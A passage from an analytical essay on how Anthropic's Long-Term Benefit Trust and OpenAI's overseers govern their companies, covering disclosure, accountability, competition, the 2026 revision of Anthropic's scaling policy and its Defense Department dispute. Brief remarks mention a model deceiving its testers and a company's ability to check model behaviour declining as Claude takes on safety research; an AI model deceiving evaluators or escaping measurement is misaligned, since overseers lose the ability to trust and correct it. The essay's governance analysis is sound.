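Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires so little disclosure. Outsiders have sometimes not even known who Anthropic's trustees were. Jason Matheny left the Trust in December 2023, but Zach Stein-Perlman still thought Matheny was a trustee when TIME wrote about the Trust in May 2024. Stein-Perlman corrected *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* and complained that Anthropic had not made the departure public.

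Anthropic now announces new trustees and has started publishing an annual account of its mission, though Delaware law would have allowed a private report every two years. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith".

The report assesses progress towards five aims, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and ends with two pages of commentary from the Trust. Amodei's examples include more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security teams found with Claude. Such results show that Anthropic's products can be useful, but they are poor evidence of how well the trustees oversee the company. Anthropic also chose the aims itself, and experts told the Associated Press that it has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

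OpenAI has disclosed less about its mission but more about its overseers, mostly because the law or a court required it to. The foundation files public tax returns, and the chair of its safety committee testified about two delays. OpenAI Group has not published its first annual mission report, and the documents that define the committee's exact authority are still private. Neither company publishes minutes or votes from its overseers' meetings.

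### Are trustees like central bankers?

Democracies often give power to unelected people. A government facing an election may want low interest rates even if they will cause inflation later, so many countries leave that decision to a central bank. For a similar reason, judges can keep their jobs after unpopular rulings. An AI company's board faces a comparable temptation, because a new model brings in revenue immediately, while any harm may come later and fall on people who never used it. Overseers who own no shares have less reason to give in to it, and experts are more likely than most voters to understand the risk.

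When Ben Bernanke became one of Anthropic's trustees, Anthropic (2026) quoted him as saying that AI's effects would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". He had already held unelected power as chair of the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. But Congress created the Federal Reserve, and its governors have to explain themselves far more often than the trustees do.

| | Anthropic's trustees | OpenAI Foundation's directors | Federal Reserve's governors |
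| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses them? | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | Existing directors | The president, with the Senate's approval |
| Who can hold them to their task? | The company and some large shareholders | Two attorneys general, through the courts | Congress, which can question them and rewrite their mandate |
| What do they regularly publish? | A commentary in the company's annual report | Tax returns | A statement after each interest-rate meeting, and minutes three weeks later |

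Courts are subject to similar checks. Judges give written reasons for important decisions, higher courts can reverse them, and legislatures can rewrite most of the laws they apply. Congress could regulate Anthropic or summon its trustees to a hearing, but it has not given the trustees a task, and they do not have to explain themselves to it regularly.

Anthropic's trustees lack some of the job security that makes central bankers and judges independent. A full term as a Federal Reserve governor lasts 14 years, and federal judges can serve for life. A trustee needs the votes of colleagues every year to keep the seat, and so may hesitate to be the only one who objects.

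The trustees are easier to defend when compared with the people who would otherwise hold their power. Without the Trust, founders and investors, whom the public did not elect either, would choose all seven of Anthropic's directors. The trustees can press the company to be more careful than the law requires, but they cannot allow it to break the law. This power requires a weaker public mandate than setting interest rates for a whole country does. The defence is less convincing where no law limits a dangerous use of AI, because the trustees may then be the last people able to prevent it.

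### Why these people?

Critics object that a few private individuals decide matters that could affect everyone. Fried and Reiter describe the overseers at both companies as "self-appointed". Kevin Frazier called relying on five trustees a gamble on their character. He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. It may do both, because founders tend to pick people who share their view of the mission, which protects that view even if it is wrong.

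Altman sits on the OpenAI foundation's board, which chooses its own new members, so he has a say in who oversees him. According to Gioino, Fried argues that Altman selected OpenAI's current board, but this is an overstatement, since Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat.

People disagree about what benefits humanity, so the overseers' own views on it also matter. One of the five aims on the page introducing Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* is for democracies to lead in AI. Many people would support that aim, but some of the billions of people who live outside democracies would see it as one side's political goal. In October 2026, all four trustees worked at organisations based in the United States.

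Expertise could justify giving power to unelected trustees, but the Trust has lost much of its expertise in AI safety. Stein-Perlman complained in 2024 that Matheny and Paul Christiano, whom he considered its two AI safety experts, had left and that nobody had replaced them. The Trust still had no such specialist in October 2026, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's view that it is not really a safety body. Kahn reported that the newest trustee at that time, the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, uses AI in his research every day and has written about whether scientists can reproduce AI-assisted results. That experience is valuable, but it is not expertise in AI safety, such as knowing how a model might deceive its testers.

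Generalists may be good at choosing directors, but the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on AI risks and must approve some of its Risk Reports. The lack of a specialist is a weakness in that work. A full-time trustee with a background in AI safety who talked regularly to Anthropic's researchers would address much of this concern.

Having good trustees today does not guarantee good ones later. Fried told Gioino that anyone designing such an arrangement should imagine less agreeable successors, like those at Ben & Jerry's. In the months after the 2021 West Bank decision, Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value, and several US states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. The dispute may not explain the whole fall. Unilever's investors had no say in the decision, and the directors did not get what they wanted either, because Unilever arranged for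 Ben & Jerry's sales in the West Bank to continue.

### Publishing documents and reasons

Publishing the governing documents is the easiest remedy, and Meta offers a precedent. It funds a separate Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board (2023) published its trust agreement and the amendments. In one clause, the trust's funders state that their platforms "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual posts. Because the wording is public, readers can judge how firm that promise is. OpenAI could likewise publish the contract and board resolution that define its safety committee's powers.

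Publication does not let anyone overrule the overseers, though it may help a hostile investor find weaknesses in their position.

Overseers could also publish reasons for their decisions. For example, Anthropic's trustees could report each year why they chose a director, which plans they questioned and how management responded. Outsiders could then judge the trustees' work, and the trustees would find it harder to lower their standards unnoticed.

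But public criticism from the trustees could move Anthropic's share price, and a shareholder could quote it in a lawsuit accusing them of neglecting returns. Trustees who feared this might object less often. The Federal Reserve deals with a similar problem by waiting about five years to release full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings. A one-year delay might be enough for AI, since companies replace their models quickly.

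### Giving the public a seat

A public body could appoint some of the trustees. With one seat out of five, its appointee could see what the Trust was doing but could not decide anything alone. With three, the public body would control the Trust and, through it, most of Anthropic's board. That might be dangerous if a government wanted AI for its armed forces or was rushing to get ahead of another country. It could use the Trust, which is meant to restrain the company, to remove safeguards.

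Choosing people by lot would make it harder for a government or the founders to appoint their allies. Ireland used this method for its Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, in which 99 people heard from experts and recommended changes to abortion law. The assembly advised parliament, and the final decision went to a referendum. A similar panel could tell Anthropic's trustees which risks the public would accept and for what benefits. It would be much less suited to judging a technical report a week before a release, and whoever briefed its members would have a lot of influence over them.

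Anthropic has instead given its employees a vote in some disputes over one of the Trust's directors. Rijo reported that employees lose their voting stock if they join a competitor. A researcher who left for a rival over safety concerns would therefore have no vote in a later dispute about those concerns.

### Letting outsiders go to court

Courts could protect the mission more easily if companies defined it more precisely. *AI Governance*, published by the investment firm Variant, suggests a mission that a court could measure, such as releasing the most advanced models only after a named safety evaluation. It also argues that the body protecting the mission should have the right to block certain actions, including releases above a defined risk threshold, because a company can consult overseers and then ignore them.

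Letting outsiders sue would be more practical under a precise rule, because a judge would not have to decide what benefits humanity. Delaware law already allows a purpose trust to name an enforcer, who need not own shares in the company. A nonprofit specialising in AI safety might have the knowledge and motivation to fill that role well.

However, the company could use the same precise rule against the trustees. If they tried to stop a model because of an unforeseen danger, the company's lawyers could argue that the model had not crossed any listed threshold. A competitor might also pay for a lawsuit just to delay a launch.

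### Each check is also a way to overrule

These remedies have different effects on safety, depending on whether the new body can block a halt or demand one. Suppose the trustees and a second body each recognise 80% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones. If they make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Rule | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted |
| --- | --- | --- |
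| Trustees decide alone | 80% | 10% |
| Both must agree to a halt | 64% | 1% |
| Either can order a halt | 96% | 19% |

In practice the differences would be smaller, because both would probably depend on the company's own tests and so would make many of the same mistakes.

Anthropic's main checks on its trustees are closer to the rule that both must agree. Shareholders may be able to end the Trust, and employees can help block its choice of one director, but neither can make the trustees act against a dangerous model. An independent enforcer could put pressure on trustees who did too little, and if it could sue only over inaction, it would not give the company another way to undo a halt. Shareholders would still have a strong incentive to restrain trustees who halted too much.

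## Can a lock protect the mission from competition?

Even trustees whom nobody could overrule might let a dangerous model go ahead if they believed that falling behind less careful rivals would be worse for humanity. A lock changes who makes that decision, but it doesn't slow the rivals. In 2026 Anthropic cited competition when it dropped one of its main safety promises, and there is no public sign that the Trust objected. But in the same month its leaders refused a demand from the US government, which hurt the company considerably.

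### Would loyal overseers race too?

The argument that a lock cannot help has four premises:

1. A safety mission is about what happens to the world, so a company can fail it by standing aside.
2. If the company holds back, its rivals will build equally powerful models anyway.
3. Those rivals will be less careful.
4. A company that falls behind loses the money, staff and influence it needs to make AI safer.

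If all four are true, overseers who care only about the mission should vote to keep up with competitors, just as managers who care about profit would. The stated purposes of OpenAI and Anthropic allow this, since neither clearly forbids building a dangerous model before someone else does.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a moderate version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that refusing to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

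The fourth premise is the weakest, because it equates a short delay with a permanent halt. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, and that six more weeks of work would cut this to 1%. Suppose also that if the company stays among the leaders for years, it will reduce the risk from everyone else's models by 3 percentage points. Giving up for good would remove 2 points of risk and add 3, so the company should stay in the race. But if it would lose only a tenth of its influence by waiting six weeks, the delay would remove 1 point of risk and add only 0.3. Releasing now would be better only if the delay reduced the company's influence by more than a third.

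The third premise is also doubtful, because every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and the people comparing developers usually benefit from the answer. The second premise is partly self-fulfilling, since each company's speed gives the others a reason to hurry.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company would keep racing even if it knew that the others would stop. But a company that cares about its mission should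 want to slow down if the others do, so its main problem is whether it can trust them to.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

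On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards, but some stronger measures it had promised, such as security good enough to keep governments from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry. The company now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused and the rest did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. These claims are nearly identical to the second, third and fourth premises. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before competition had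 forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

The promise always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the 2026 revision, Anthropic starts from the weaker standard and will adopt some of the stronger measures only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

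Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but came to see it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger a pause. But they accepted that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps new regulation, while a Risk Report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway will probably cause less alarm.

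Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued that making such specific commitments had been a mistake. He had not worked at Anthropic when the company made them. He may be right, but a mission lock is supposed to help in cases like this, where new people sincerely conclude that an old promise was unwise.

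The Trust had little formal power over the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure in February, the trustees could advise against the change but not veto it. The directors they had chosen were not yet a majority of the board. Anthropic has not published the trustees' advice or the directors' votes, so the trustees may have objected, agreed or asked for something in return.

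Some of the later changes helped the Trust. In April Anthropic gave the trustees regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and the right to approve the reviewers. However, the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy again, so it can withdraw these rights and the trustees' existing say over some Risk Reports.

The leaders' judgement explains the February revision better than the governance structure does. Managers proposed the revision for reasons they have defended in detail, and the structure allowed it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal governance does. The revision is consistent with that claim, but it does not show that Anthropic's stated reasons were insincere.

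### Slowing down only with everyone else

In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development on the condition that several well-funded leading laboratories, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz read its October listing document as taking much the same position.

Anthropic has made two narrower promises to delay models. The first applies if it has a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a convincing case for its safety, in which case Anthropic will hold back until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which some companies are careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases.

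Anthropic's listing document warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate AI research. The company's scaling policy treats that ability as especially dangerous because it could make every other risk develop very quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a related admission that Claude already does a growing share of the company's safety research, and that Anthropic's ability to measure whether its models are behaving as intended "may decline". Companies list every serious risk in such documents, so the warning about rivals is not a formal plan, but a director who took it seriously would find it hard to vote against automating research.

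Amodei wants the law to solve this problem. He wrote in September that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in November Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. Asking for a rule that binds everyone is consistent with refusing to follow it alone. However, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his first proposal, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

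Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model is good evidence against the fourth premise, because the company evidently thought it could slow down alone for a while without doing itself serious harm. It is not known whether the Trust had any part in the decision.

### OpenAI's promises about its rivals

The OpenAI Charter promises that if a careful rival that shares OpenAI's values is close to building AGI, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. This promise contradicts the case for racing, because it means OpenAI could fulfil its mission even if such a rival built AGI first.

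The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but Not For Private Gain found little public sign of how the company regarded it. The campaign asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment and describe any preparations to carry it out. This is becoming urgent, because Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was roughly right, at least one rival is probably close too.

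OpenAI could avoid acting on its Charter promise without breaking the wording, by arguing that it would reach AGI first or that a rival did not share its values. Nobody outside the company has a clear right to decide either question. The promise came closest to being tested in 2023, when the old board briefly discussed merging with Anthropic, but the talks took place during a leadership crisis, and it is unclear whether the Charter was the reason for them.

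The OpenAI Foundation could settle some of this in advance. If it doesn't, the decision will fall to executives who have spent years trying to beat competitors. The Foundation's directors could define how close a rival must be and ask outside experts to judge whether the rival is careful enough. They could also choose company directors who accept the promise.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

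These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition, particularly the requirement to remain safer than the rival. But a company could still lower its standards repeatedly, as long as it stayed slightly safer than the worst developer. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. If management tried to, the Safety and Security Committee could probably insist on the original safeguards, since it can require more than the company's own thresholds do. Anthropic's trustees had no comparable power over the February revision.

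### The dispute with the Defense Department

In February 2026, Anthropic also refused a request from a customer, the Defense Department, to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. It objected that this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

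Anthropic challenged the designation in court. According to Nolan, a federal district court largely agreed in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation even if it won, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

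Competition was a reason to agree here as well, because the military could turn to a less careful supplier if Anthropic refused. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon that month. Amodei and his colleagues could have decided that Anthropic would do more good by staying involved and pressing for limits. They refused anyway, which shows that people who sincerely believe in the mission can reject a bargain that would keep them competitive.

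Anthropic lost government business through this refusal but could keep improving its models, and three months later investors gave it $65 billion. A long pause would have threatened its place among the leading developers. Its leaders seem more willing to lose a customer than to lose that place, which may explain why they stood firm on military use in the same month that they dropped the promise to pause.

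There is no public evidence that the Trust or the board ordered the refusal. The structure may still have helped, because a PBC's directors can consider the people whom surveillance or autonomous weapons would harm, and an angry investor would have had little chance of replacing them. But an ordinary board could also have defended the decision as protecting the company's reputation. The simplest explanation is the leaders' own convictions, which a future chief executive might not share.

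### What overseers could add

Overseers cannot slow a rival, but they could stop managers from weakening a safety promise merely by citing a rival. Anthropic may publish a new version of its scaling policy on the day it takes effect, so outsiders can object only afterwards. The trustees could ask for a rule requiring the company to publish its reasons and wait, for example, 60 days before weakening any commitment. The company would have to explain which rival it feared, how long keeping the promise would delay its models and what it would lose from that delay. The change could then take effect only if the trustees approved it and published their own reasons.

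Managers can publish their reasons voluntarily, as Anthropic did in February. But they can also skip doing so when it is inconvenient, and they are judging their own decisions. A rule that only the trustees could waive would still apply when a launch was close. It would need an exception for emergencies, such as a safeguard that turned out to be dangerous.

Overseers could also check the claim that rivals are less careful. When Anthropic justifies going ahead by comparing itself with other companies, it must describe in its Risk Report how their abilities and safeguards compare with its own. The trustees could use their right to an outside review to have specialists test that comparison. Some uncertainty would remain because reviewers would know much less about rivals' unreleased models than about Anthropic's.

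Overseers might also help companies trust each other's offers to slow down. Anthropic has promised to match careful rivals, but its board can withdraw the promise by changing a policy. Rivals would have more reason to believe the promise if withdrawing it required the trustees' consent and outside evaluators checked that Anthropic was keeping it. OpenAI could give its safety committee the same veto. Competitors that agreed to delay their products might still break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission. They would also need a way to include developers that have no independent overseers.
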